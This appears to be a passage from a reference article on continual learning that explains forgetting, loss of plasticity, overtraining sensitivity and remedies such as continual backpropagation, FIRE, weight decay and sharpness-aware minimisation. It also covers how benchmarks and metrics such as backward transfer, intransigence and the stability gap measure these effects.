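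The amount of forgetting depends on the angles between the two tasks' inputs. Training once on each task causes no forgetting, whatever their answers, if every angle is either 0° (the same direction) or 90° (no overlap). For a single angle θ, the worst-case forgetting is proportional to cos²θ (1 − cos²θ), which is largest at 45°. The inputs in the two-weight example, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are 45° apart, so it shows about as much forgetting as two compatible tasks can cause.

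This result need not contradict the resistor experiment, where forgetting increased steadily as the tasks diverged, because the two studies vary different things. The resistor tasks kept the same inputs and changed the required answers, while Evron and colleagues change the inputs and assume that the answers never conflict. Greater similarity between tasks can therefore increase or reduce interference, depending on the kind of similarity.

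The order of the tasks matters as much as their content. If a learner sees each task only once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to total. Forgetting is worst when the tasks change gradually, so that each is close to the one before but the last is almost at right angles to most of the early ones. If the tasks return in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting falls towards zero even without stored data. When the two-weight model alternates between its tasks, its answer on the old task after each round of training on the new one is ½, then ¾, then ⅞. When two tasks are very similar, the model forgets little at first but recovers slowly, so the angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting shrinks with repetition, from 45° after one cycle to 30° after two.

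The same mathematics describes some extremely wide neural networks, whose weights change so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of them. Language models do not consistently stay this close to linear when fine-tuned. In Su and Zhang's experiments, every recorded loss of an eligible fact occurred where the response to training had changed by at least as much as the fact's margin, which is where a linear description is least reliable. Evron and colleagues also assume that training always drives the error on the current task to zero, so their analysis covers forgetting but not the loss of the ability to learn, which sometimes happens in real networks.

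## How networks lose the ability to learn

Penalties and replay are designed for networks that learn new material easily, and they limit how much those networks forget. After long training, however, many networks become worse at learning anything new, even when they don't need to retain earlier tasks. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is a separate failure from forgetting. An untrained network has no earlier knowledge to draw on, yet it usually learns well, so forgetting cannot explain why a trained network would learn less than a fresh one from the same data and the same amount of training.

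Psychologists had seen an early form of this, called entrenchment, in small networks. Machine learning researchers mostly came across it later, when they tried to keep larger networks up to date.

### Warm starts

A company whose data grows every day could save a lot of computing with a warm start, which means continuing to train yesterday's model instead of starting again from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, simulated this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on a random half of the training images until it stopped improving, and then on all of them. They trained a second network on all the images from the start. The first half of the data stayed in the training set and the task never changed, so nothing in the setup should have made the warm-started network forget what it had learned.

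Both networks fitted their training images equally well, but the warm-started one was less accurate on images it had not seen. With plain gradient descent on small random batches, an 18-layer residual network (a common design for image recognition) reached 56.2% accuracy from random weights and 51.7% from the warm start. With the Adam optimiser, it reached 78.0% and 74.4%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (41.4% against 35.0% with Adam), and almost disappeared on an easier set of house numbers. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost very little accuracy. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to produce the gap. When Ash and Adams supplied the images 1,000 at a time, the gap grew as more arrived.

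Some choices of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with the warm-start weights. These networks performed well by discarding what they had learned in the first round of training.

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb, which discards only part of the earlier training. Before each new round, it replaces every weight θ with

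λθ + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is small and random. Shrinking does surprisingly little harm. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a network has three layers of weights and no constant terms, halving every weight divides all its outputs by eight, so the class with the highest score stays the same and the network only becomes less confident. In warm-started networks, new images had produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrink and perturb made the two more equal. A smaller λ tended to give better accuracy but longer training, so the method still gives up some of the head start in return for plasticity.

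### Thousands of tasks in a row

A warm start involves only one change of data, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports training networks on thousands of tasks. The researchers took 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures, and paired them at random, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 images, and the researchers then tested it on 200 others. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well. The researchers did not test it on earlier tasks, and it could overwrite what it had learned from them.

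On the early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they did worse. Accuracy often rose over the first tasks before it fell, so a short experiment could have missed the decline or suggested that networks learn better as they see more tasks.

In a second experiment, the team trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping all the old ones in the training data. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the older network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's. The third experiment used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. A simulated ant-like robot learned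 to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Although the floor never changed, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. For every hidden unit, it keeps a running score of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

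u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. At intervals the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb the network's answers. The new unit's score is then zero, which would make it the next to be replaced, so the algorithm leaves it alone for a set number of steps. Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 steps. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and on the ImageNet tasks continual backpropagation did better than every other method tested.

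The paper concludes that gradient descent alone is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a continuing source of randomness, but its own results are less clear-cut. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and adds no randomness, kept improving accuracy over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well for the robot because it made the weights too small for the system to settle on good behaviour.

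### Suspected causes

One cause is that units become inactive. If the input to a rectified linear unit is negative for every example, its output and slope are always zero. The gradients for its incoming weights are proportional to the slope, and those for its outgoing weights are proportional to the output, so all of these gradients are zero. The unit then stays off unless changes in earlier layers revive it. A network with many such units has less capacity than its size suggests. The flat ends of the sigmoid function similarly slowed learning in older networks.

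Large weights can slow learning even when every unit is active. Many networks include normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's output to a standard size. If such a step directly follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights by c leaves the normalised output unchanged but makes the gradient c times smaller. Because the weights are also c times larger, the relative change from one step of plain gradient descent is c² times smaller. Doubling the weights therefore has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four.

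Features can also collapse, meaning that different units come to respond in nearly the same way. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to account for 99% of a layer's activity. If 512 units all carry multiples of one signal, the head has one usable number instead of 512. To learn a new task that depends on some other distinction, the network must first build a feature for it, but similar units tend to stay alike because they receive similar gradients.

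All three changes appeared as Dohare and colleagues' networks lost plasticity, and continual backpropagation reduced all three. Its success therefore doesn't show which change causes the loss, or whether all three are symptoms of something else.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with images and robots. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, in eight sizes from 5 million to 314 million parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table, which converts each token (a word or part of a word) into numbers.

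Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each language was one task of 5 billion tokens, so a full cycle took 40 billion. The models trained for up to 48 cycles, with fresh text in each. At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. The score was the area under the copy's error curve during this test, which is large if the copy starts badly or improves slowly.

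At first, most models learned Vietnamese better as they saw more of the other languages. Later the trend reversed in every model. The researchers took the lowest point of each smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss. It came after 6 tasks in the 5-million-parameter model, 62 in the 106-million model and 118 in the 314-million model. They then fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tasks before the onset. With an exponent below 1, each doubling of model size delays the onset by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

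| Parameters | Onset by the fitted power law | Onset by a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 1.9 trillion tokens |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion tokens | 12.6 trillion tokens |
| 100 billion | 81 trillion tokens | 180 trillion tokens |

The first two power-law figures come from the study. The 81 trillion figure and the straight-line column are this reference's own calculations from the study's published coefficients, and the 81 trillion is an extrapolation to a model more than 300 times larger than any in the fit. The two formulas fit the eight measured onsets almost equally well, although the power law better predicted a model left out of the fit. Their predictions differ by a factor of more than two at 100 billion parameters. The exponent's standard error is about 0.10, so the data do not firmly exclude an exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional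 to model size. The measurements clearly show a later onset in larger models, but the claim of diminishing returns from size is much less secure.

The effects are also small. Before its decline, the 53-million-parameter model had improved on its first Vietnamese score by only 0.5%, and the 314-million model by a little over 1.5%. The last language before the test mattered as much. The 27-million model scored 2% worse after Japanese than after English, so the researchers used only languages with similar effects on Vietnamese when they located where each model's decline began. A model can still learn after its decline begins. The 27-million model reached its best score after 80 billion tokens but fell below its first score only after 320 billion.

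Constant switching between languages could have caused the decline, so the researchers also trained models of the three smallest sizes on a steady mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, though the 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score only after 475 billion tokens. This result is relevant to ordinary pretraining, which also uses a broad mixture rather than a sequence of separate tasks.

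None of the suspected causes accounted for the decline in every model. In the 106-million model, the average weight size fell between the 8th and 20th cycles as its ability to learn got worse. In the 53-million model, the weights grew while its ability to learn was still improving. That model also accumulated inactive units, and more than 95% of the units in its eighth layer were nearly silent. But the 12-million model, which had the most severe loss of those examined closely, showed no increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

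The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from earlier tokens. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the whole text, while others came to concentrate it on very few tokens. Either change could make a head less useful, but the timing again differed between models. Heads with evenly spread attention became more common before the onset in the 106-million model and after it in the 12-million model.

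### Rigid or fragile?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared their formula with an earlier result on larger models, from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version was worse after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on general benchmarks, roughly the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

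Both findings are consistent with the formula's predicted onsets of 1.8 and 9 trillion tokens, but they are weak evidence for it. The absence of decline at 3 trillion tokens doesn't show that decline would begin at 9 trillion, and the two studies may not have measured the same failure. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining harmed some of the model's older abilities but not the new skill. By the usual definitions, this is worse forgetting rather than loss of plasticity.

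Springer and colleagues attribute overtraining to a growing sensitivity to any change in the weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to small models and found that it did more damage the longer a model had trained. They show how this can happen in a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but noise in the weights then adds an error of about 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. Learning the feature therefore lowers the total error only if σ exceeds 2dγ². If that threshold is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1. A later feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the network would have had less error after the noise if training had stopped before it learned that feature.

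Fine-tuning is a more purposeful change than noise, but the damage it does depends on curvature in a similar way. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the increase in the old loss as approximately

½ · d² · κ

where d is now the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. This is the remainder that the first-order rule leaves out. If the curvature becomes four times as large, the weights can move only half as far for the same amount of forgetting.

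*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the curvature comes mainly from lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which developers usually do because it improves the finished model. In simpler settings, curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, steps of size η become unstable. Lowering η raises the limit. Rofin and colleagues estimated curvature in several open models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. In the 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

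Experiments that changed the learning-rate schedule support them. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. These models were sometimes worse at the end of pretraining than models whose learning rate had decayed, but they were consistently better after fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues varied how long the learning rate took to fall in a 60-million-parameter model. Lowering it over 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best combinations of new learning and retention.

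The falling learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, every model finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those with more training were more sensitive. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues lowered the learning rate within a task only to restart its warm-up, but their models still gradually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The schedule that Rofin and colleagues describe therefore did not cause that decline.

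The two camps also describe overtraining in opposite terms. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count it as loss of plasticity, while Rofin and colleagues place overtrained models nearer the plastic end of the trade-off because they change and forget easily. Fragility describes most of the evidence better. A fragile model can still learn poorly, because it needs smaller steps to protect its old abilities and may then learn less in the same amount of training. The whole trade-off curve has become worse, and the learning rate only determines whether the loss appears in the old abilities or the new ones. But some cases do count as loss of plasticity. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes worsened small models' performance on the new task, even after they had tuned the learning rate for it.

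### Does restoring plasticity cost stability?

Resetting part of a network causes no forgetting if that part holds no old knowledge. In the two-weight model, w2 held none. A unit that is inactive on all old and new inputs also holds none, so replacing it adds capacity without causing forgetting.

Continual backpropagation relies on this, but it scores a unit by its recent contribution. Earlier contributions lose 1% of their weight at each step, so after a few hundred steps the score reflects almost only the current data. If the old data is gone, a unit that only an old task needs will receive a low score, and the algorithm may replace it. Dohare and colleagues' experiments could not detect this problem because they either kept the old classes in training or never tested the old tasks.

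Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, try to limit the cost directly. A layer's weight matrix W strengthens some patterns in its input and weakens others. Their method, FIRE, measures this unevenness as ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when the matrix treats all patterns equally. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reducing it limits curvature, evens out the activity of the units and keeps features from collapsing. They measure lost knowledge as ‖W − W̃‖², the sum of the squared changes to the weights. FIRE then picks the matrix W̃ with no unevenness that is closest to the old one:

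W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

If a matrix multiplies one pattern by 3 and another by 0.1, FIRE sets both factors to 1 and leaves the patterns unchanged. Five rounds of a simple matrix calculation approximate this result and add less than 1% to the training time.

In one language experiment, a model with 100 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles and then on a mix of those articles and a larger collection of web text. FIRE gave better results than shrink and perturb or ordinary continued training, including when the first stage had gone on too long. Resetting all the weights was worse than leaving them unchanged, so the knowledge lost in a full reset outweighed the plasticity gained. FIRE also did best in two of three warm-start tests on images, while a method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink each weight did better in the third. Continual backpropagation did poorly in these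 tests, despite its success in Dohare and colleagues' work. The networks and training procedures differed, and methods that keep a network able to fit new data do not necessarily improve its accuracy on unseen examples.

FIRE's measure of lost knowledge counts changes to all weights equally, as a uniform penalty does. The experiments also assumed continued access to the old data, so a network could relearn whatever the reset had damaged. In that setting, stability means keeping enough knowledge to learn faster than a network trained from scratch. How much a network would forget after a FIRE reset without the old data is unknown.

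Developers can also make a model easier to fine-tune by changing the weight decay used in pretraining. At each step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant, usually 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied this constant in models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned the results on twelve tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the best value they tried was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for one pretrained on 140. A larger constant makes the effects of earlier updates fade faster. At the peak learning rate in one of their billion-parameter runs, a weight that received no gradient would take about 17,000 steps to halve with a constant of 0.1, which is longer than the entire run, and about 1,700 steps with a constant of 1.0.

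The trade-off is clearest in the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Raising the weight decay constant from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and lowered average accuracy on five general benchmarks from 61% to 60%, but gave the best results after fine-tuning. At 1.0, the loss was 2.706 and general accuracy was 56%, yet the model still did better than the one with the usual constant on the tasks it was fine-tuned for. The paper concludes that weight decay does not seem to affect general accuracy before fine-tuning, which fits the small drop at 0.3 but not the larger one at 1.0.

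Han, Bordt and colleagues also measured stability, as the change in accuracy on the same five benchmarks between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. The models that learned the new tasks best usually also had higher general accuracy after fine-tuning. Some of them had still lost more accuracy than the others, which is possible if they started higher. This counts as a loss of stability if one judges by the size of the drop, but not if one judges by the final score. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so their formula does not show whether stronger weight decay would delay the onset of plasticity loss.

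The best evidence that stability and plasticity need not conflict comes from reducing the curvature of the loss. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights where the loss stays low even if they shift. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way was fine-tuned on computer code, its loss on general text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. SAM had therefore shifted the trade-off curve. Combining SAM with elastic weight consolidation also gave better results than using that penalty on a conventionally pretrained model.

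SAM also reduced forgetting in a billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After a further 50 billion tokens with SAM, fine-tuning on mathematics caused 31% less forgetting than after the same amount of conventional training. SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, and small models trained with it were often slightly worse before fine-tuning. Using it only at the end of pretraining kept much of the benefit with little extra computation.

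## How benchmarks turn the dilemma into numbers

A network can lose old knowledge or become worse at learning new material, and a useful benchmark has to distinguish between them. In most benchmarks, researchers split a dataset into tasks, train one network on the tasks in order, and test it on all of them each time it finishes one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato record the results in a matrix, where a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i. In each column, the diagonal entry a(j, j) is the score on task j just after the network learned it. The entries below the diagonal are later scores on the same task, and the entries above it are scores from before the network trained on that task.

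### Three settings for the same data

The same dataset can make an easy benchmark or a very hard one, depending on what information the model gets with each test question. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) describes three such settings. Its main example is Split MNIST, which divides a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

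In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each test image comes from, so for an image from the second task it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told the task, but all tasks share the same possible answers. The network has to decide whether the image shows the first or second digit of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to pick the right digit out of all ten.

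*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compares twelve methods across these settings. The table shows the final accuracy, in per cent, on Split MNIST for two of them, with plain and joint training as reference points. Replay stored 100 images per digit.

| Setting | Plain training | EWC | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
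| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 20.6 | 88.8 | 98.2 |

In the class-incremental setting, plain training and EWC got hardly more than a fifth of the images right, which is about what a network scores if it answers every image with one of the two digits it learned last. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that penalties fail here because they offer no way to compare classes from different tasks. EWC can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns to separate 2 from 3, but no training batch contains both a 1 and a 2, so nothing teaches the network to tell those apart. Replay puts them in the same batch. Another solution is to learn a separate model of each class and choose the class whose model fits the image best. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, this reached 46.8% accuracy, against 49.8% for joint training,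 37.6% for replay and 8.2% for EWC. But methods of this kind used up to three times as many parameters as the others.

The name of the task works like the second input in the two-weight model, which let the model distinguish the old task from the new one. The name can also reveal much of the answer. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if each task contained a single class, knowing the task would mean knowing the answer.

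High scores in the task-incremental setting are weak evidence of progress, because dividing the available parameters into small separate networks, one per task, prevents forgetting entirely. On CIFAR-100 this approach scored 76.8%, slightly more than EWC (76.3%) or replay (76.4%). To do clearly better, a method has to use what it learned on one task to improve another.

Results also depend on tuning. Several groups had reported that EWC did badly on task-incremental Split MNIST, but van de Ven and Tolias got good results by making the penalty several orders of magnitude stronger than usual. EWC needed the stronger penalty because the tasks are so easy that the gradients almost vanish by the end of training, and so do the importance estimates EWC computes from them.

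### Accuracy, forgetting and intransigence

The most common summary of the matrix is the average accuracy over all T tasks at the end of training:

ACC = (1/T) Σⱼ a(T, j)

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the network learned it:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} [a(T, j) − a(j, j)]

A negative value means that later training did more harm than good to the earlier tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier score instead:

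F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} [max_{i<T} a(i, j) − a(T, j)]

In one example, accuracy on the first task starts at 70%, then changes to 80%, 60% and 50% as the network learns three more tasks. Forgetting is 30 points, measured from the 80% peak, but backward transfer is only −20 points because it compares the final accuracy with the initial 70%.

Neither measure shows how well the network learned a task in the first place. For that, Chaudhry and colleagues introduced intransigence:

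I(k) = a*(k) − a(k, k)

Here a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference network trained jointly on tasks 1 to k. A positive value means the continual learner is less accurate than the reference, and a negative value means it is more accurate.

Intransigence is not quite the same as a lack of plasticity, which concerns how much a network learns from a fixed amount of training. Intransigence scores can also mislead in the class-incremental setting. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, plain training ended with an average accuracy of 7.7%. If almost all of its correct answers came from the last ten classes, it got about 77% of those right. Joint training averaged 49.8%, so plain training's intransigence on the last task would be about −27. The score would be negative because the network had stopped predicting the other ninety classes, not because it had learned the last ten better than joint training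 had.

Forward transfer is a more confusing term, because researchers use it for at least two different quantities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, and subtract the accuracy b(j) of an untrained network:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j≥2} [a(j − 1, j) − b(j)]

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses the accuracy just after training on the task, and subtracts the accuracy s(j) of a separate network trained on that task alone:

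FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j≥2} [a(j, j) − s(j)]

Suppose an untrained network gets 10% of a new task right. A continual learner also gets 10% before training on the task but 85% afterwards, while a separate network trained only on that task reaches 80%. Forward transfer is 0 by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition and +5 percentage points by the other definition. Both measure how much earlier learning helps with a new task, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it before training on that task, while the other definition measures it afterwards.

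### A learner that wins by learning less

The table shows the accuracy of two hypothetical learners after each stage of training on three tasks. Joint training would score 90% on each task.

| After training on | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, task 3 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | | 90 | | |
| Task 2 | 60 | 90 | | 88 | 62 | |
| Task 3 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 87 | 60 | 55 |

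Learner A masters every task and then forgets much of it. Its average accuracy is (40 + 60 + 90)/3 = 63.3, and its backward transfer is (−50 − 30)/2 = −40. Learner B keeps what it has learned, but it learns the second and third tasks badly. Its average accuracy is 67.3 and its backward transfer is −2.5, so it scores better than A on both of the usual measures. B's poor learning shows up only in intransigence, which is 0 on every task for A but 0, 28 and 35 for B, a mean of 21.

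The measures are connected by a simple identity:

ACC = mean a* − mean I + ((T − 1)/T) · BWT

For A this gives 90 − 0 − 26.7 = 63.3, and for B it gives 90 − 21 − 1.7 = 67.3. Average accuracy adds the two kinds of loss together, so a reader cannot tell from it which one occurred. With both ACC and BWT, however, the reader can calculate the average score on newly learned tasks as ACC − ((T − 1)/T) · BWT.

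Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits shows why it is useful to measure forgetting separately from final accuracy. Plain training had a final accuracy of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points with one pass through the data, compared with 43% and −40 points with five. With one pass, it had therefore averaged only about 61% on tasks it had just trained on, against 81% for GEM, so much of its low final accuracy came from incomplete learning. With five passes, it also reached about 81% on new tasks, but then forgot far more.

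### Published methods with features that stopped improving

Some published methods produce learners like B. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes and then on another 500 in five steps of 100. The networks could store 20 images of each earlier class. To test the backbone separately from the head, the researchers froze the backbone after each stage and trained a new head on the full data for all 1,000 classes. A continual learner isn't allowed to use all that data, but using it here gave each backbone a well-trained head, so the remaining differences came mainly from the features.

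With joint training on the classes available at each stage, the features improved steadily. Accuracy with a new head rose from 60.4% after the first stage to 70.8% after the last, a gain of 10.4 points. Five of the continual learning methods changed by only −0.3 to +1.0 points, even though their backbones had been trained on 500 more classes. Plain fine-tuning with the stored images lost 8.2 points. Dynamically expandable representations, a method that adds a new backbone at every stage, came nearest to joint training, with a gain of 6.9 points.

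Kim and Han then froze a learner's backbone after the first 500 classes and trained only new parts of the head, without storing any old images. The learner ended with 60.5% accuracy in the ordinary class-incremental test, higher than every existing method they compared except dynamically expandable representations. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark while its backbone learns nothing after the first stage.

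Kim and Han accept that the benchmark's design may explain some of the lack of plasticity. A backbone trained on 500 varied classes already has features that suit many others, so it needs to change less than one that starts with a few classes. But the design can't explain all of it, because joint training showed that there was still plenty to gain from the remaining classes.

Their results also show how much a final score depends on the head. With new heads, the last backbones of two methods, LUCIR and AFC, reached nearly the same accuracy, at 62.8% and 62.9%. With the heads from each method's own training, final accuracy was 41.0% for LUCIR and 59.0% for AFC.

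### Language models measured in three places

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for language models. They trained models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks, in which a model had to identify the topic of a text, what a customer wanted, or how two things in a sentence were related. They then measured each model in three ways. They tested the trained head, which gives the answers a user would see. They also trained and tested a probe, a new linear classifier that uses the frozen features. Finally, they checked without a classifier how well the backbone's features grouped examples of the same class.

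The amount of forgetting depended on how it was measured. The model seemed to have forgotten most of the earlier tasks when tested with its trained head, but the probe could still recover nearly everything. The backbone measure fell in between, which suggests that the features had shifted but kept much of the information.

The relation between stability and plasticity also differed between the trained head, the probe and the features. Kim and colleagues measured stability by backward transfer and plasticity by a(j, j) − a(j − 1, j), the improvement from training on a task. They call this improvement forward transfer, although it matches neither of the earlier definitions. In the example with 10% before training and 85% after it, it would be 75 percentage points. Across ten backbones, the mean correlation between stability and plasticity was −0.13 at the trained head and −0.19 at the probe,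 with positive correlations for some backbones and negative ones for others. For the features themselves, the mean was −0.74, and the correlation was negative in all 150 combinations of backbone, grouping method and score.

The correlation of −0.74 is only suggestive evidence of a trade-off inside the backbone that the head hides. Part of the correlation comes from the arithmetic, because a(j, j) lowers the stability score and raises the plasticity score. If the three scores in the two formulas varied independently and by the same amount, the correlation would be −0.5 without any trade-off. It would be −0.74 if a(j, j) had nearly three times the variance of each of the other two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the shared term and rely on the comparison between the three places, because the same formulas gave no consistent correlation at the head or the probe. That comparison gives their reading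 some support, but the scores may not vary in the same proportions in all three places.

Their head-only experiment gives firmer evidence about forgetting. After the full sequence of tasks, they froze the backbone and retrained only the language model's head. They measured the improvement as a share of the gap to joint training, which averaged 96.4% accuracy. Plain sequential fine-tuning rose from 11.1% to 74.7%, closing 74.6% of the gap. Three methods based on replay or distillation (training a model to reproduce an earlier model's outputs) started at around 41%, and retraining the head closed 96% to 99% of their gap. Most of what these models appeared to have forgotten was still in the backbone, which fits other evidence that language models retain skills they seem to lose.

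For plain fine-tuning, the average combines very different results across tasks. Retraining the head removed almost the whole gap on TACRED, a set of questions about relations between people, organisations and other things named in a text. On FewRel, another relation benchmark, a gap of about 44 points remained, so the backbone itself had lost information useful for that task.

Retraining the head also changed the measured plasticity. Before a model trains on a new set of labels, its head is unlikely to produce them, so part of the later improvement is learning which words to answer with. In one case, a 410-million-parameter model's apparent gain from training on TACRED tasks fell from 94.4 points to 4.9 when the head was retrained both before and after that training. The model could distinguish most of the relations before it trained on them. For most methods, retraining the head changed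 the gain much less on the topic and intent tasks.

The researchers could adapt the head to each task before testing it, so a deployed model would not reach these recovery figures. In a more realistic version, they adjusted the head once after each stage, using about one stored example per class. In four tests on a model with about a billion parameters, this raised final accuracy by 23.8 points on average, which is a large improvement for so little data but much smaller than the gains in the main experiment.

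The models in the main comparison were also small, with at most about 600 million parameters for those that generate text. The researchers tested plain fine-tuning on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that size improved feature retention more consistently than plasticity. Every task's answer was a short label. A new head may be enough to restore a choice among labels, but writing a program or a proof depends on many steps in the backbone working together. The researchers did not test whether such skills are as easy to recover.

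### What happens between the tests

The usual matrix has one row per task, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes while a network is learning a task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks often collapses at the start of a new task and then recovers, a pattern they call the stability gap.

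They first saw it with replay, which is among the best methods for preventing forgetting. On 100 classes of small photographs, divided into 20 tasks, a network with replay ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. The researchers also took the lowest accuracy on each old task at any point since the network had learned it. These low points averaged 0.5%, below the 1% expected from random guessing among the 100 classes. They may have come at different times, so the network was not necessarily that bad at every old task at once. Still, it had almost completely failed at each old task at some point, and tests at the end of each task would not have revealed this.

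The two-weight model shows how this can happen. The old task's gradient is zero at the start, so at first only the new task's gradient changes the weights, even with replay. With a learning rate of 0.1, the answer to the old input falls from 1 to 0.71 in eight steps. By then the old error is large enough for its gradient to outweigh the new task's, and the answer begins to rise. It takes about 98 steps to get back to 0.99. The model would solve the old task both in a test before training and in another at the end.

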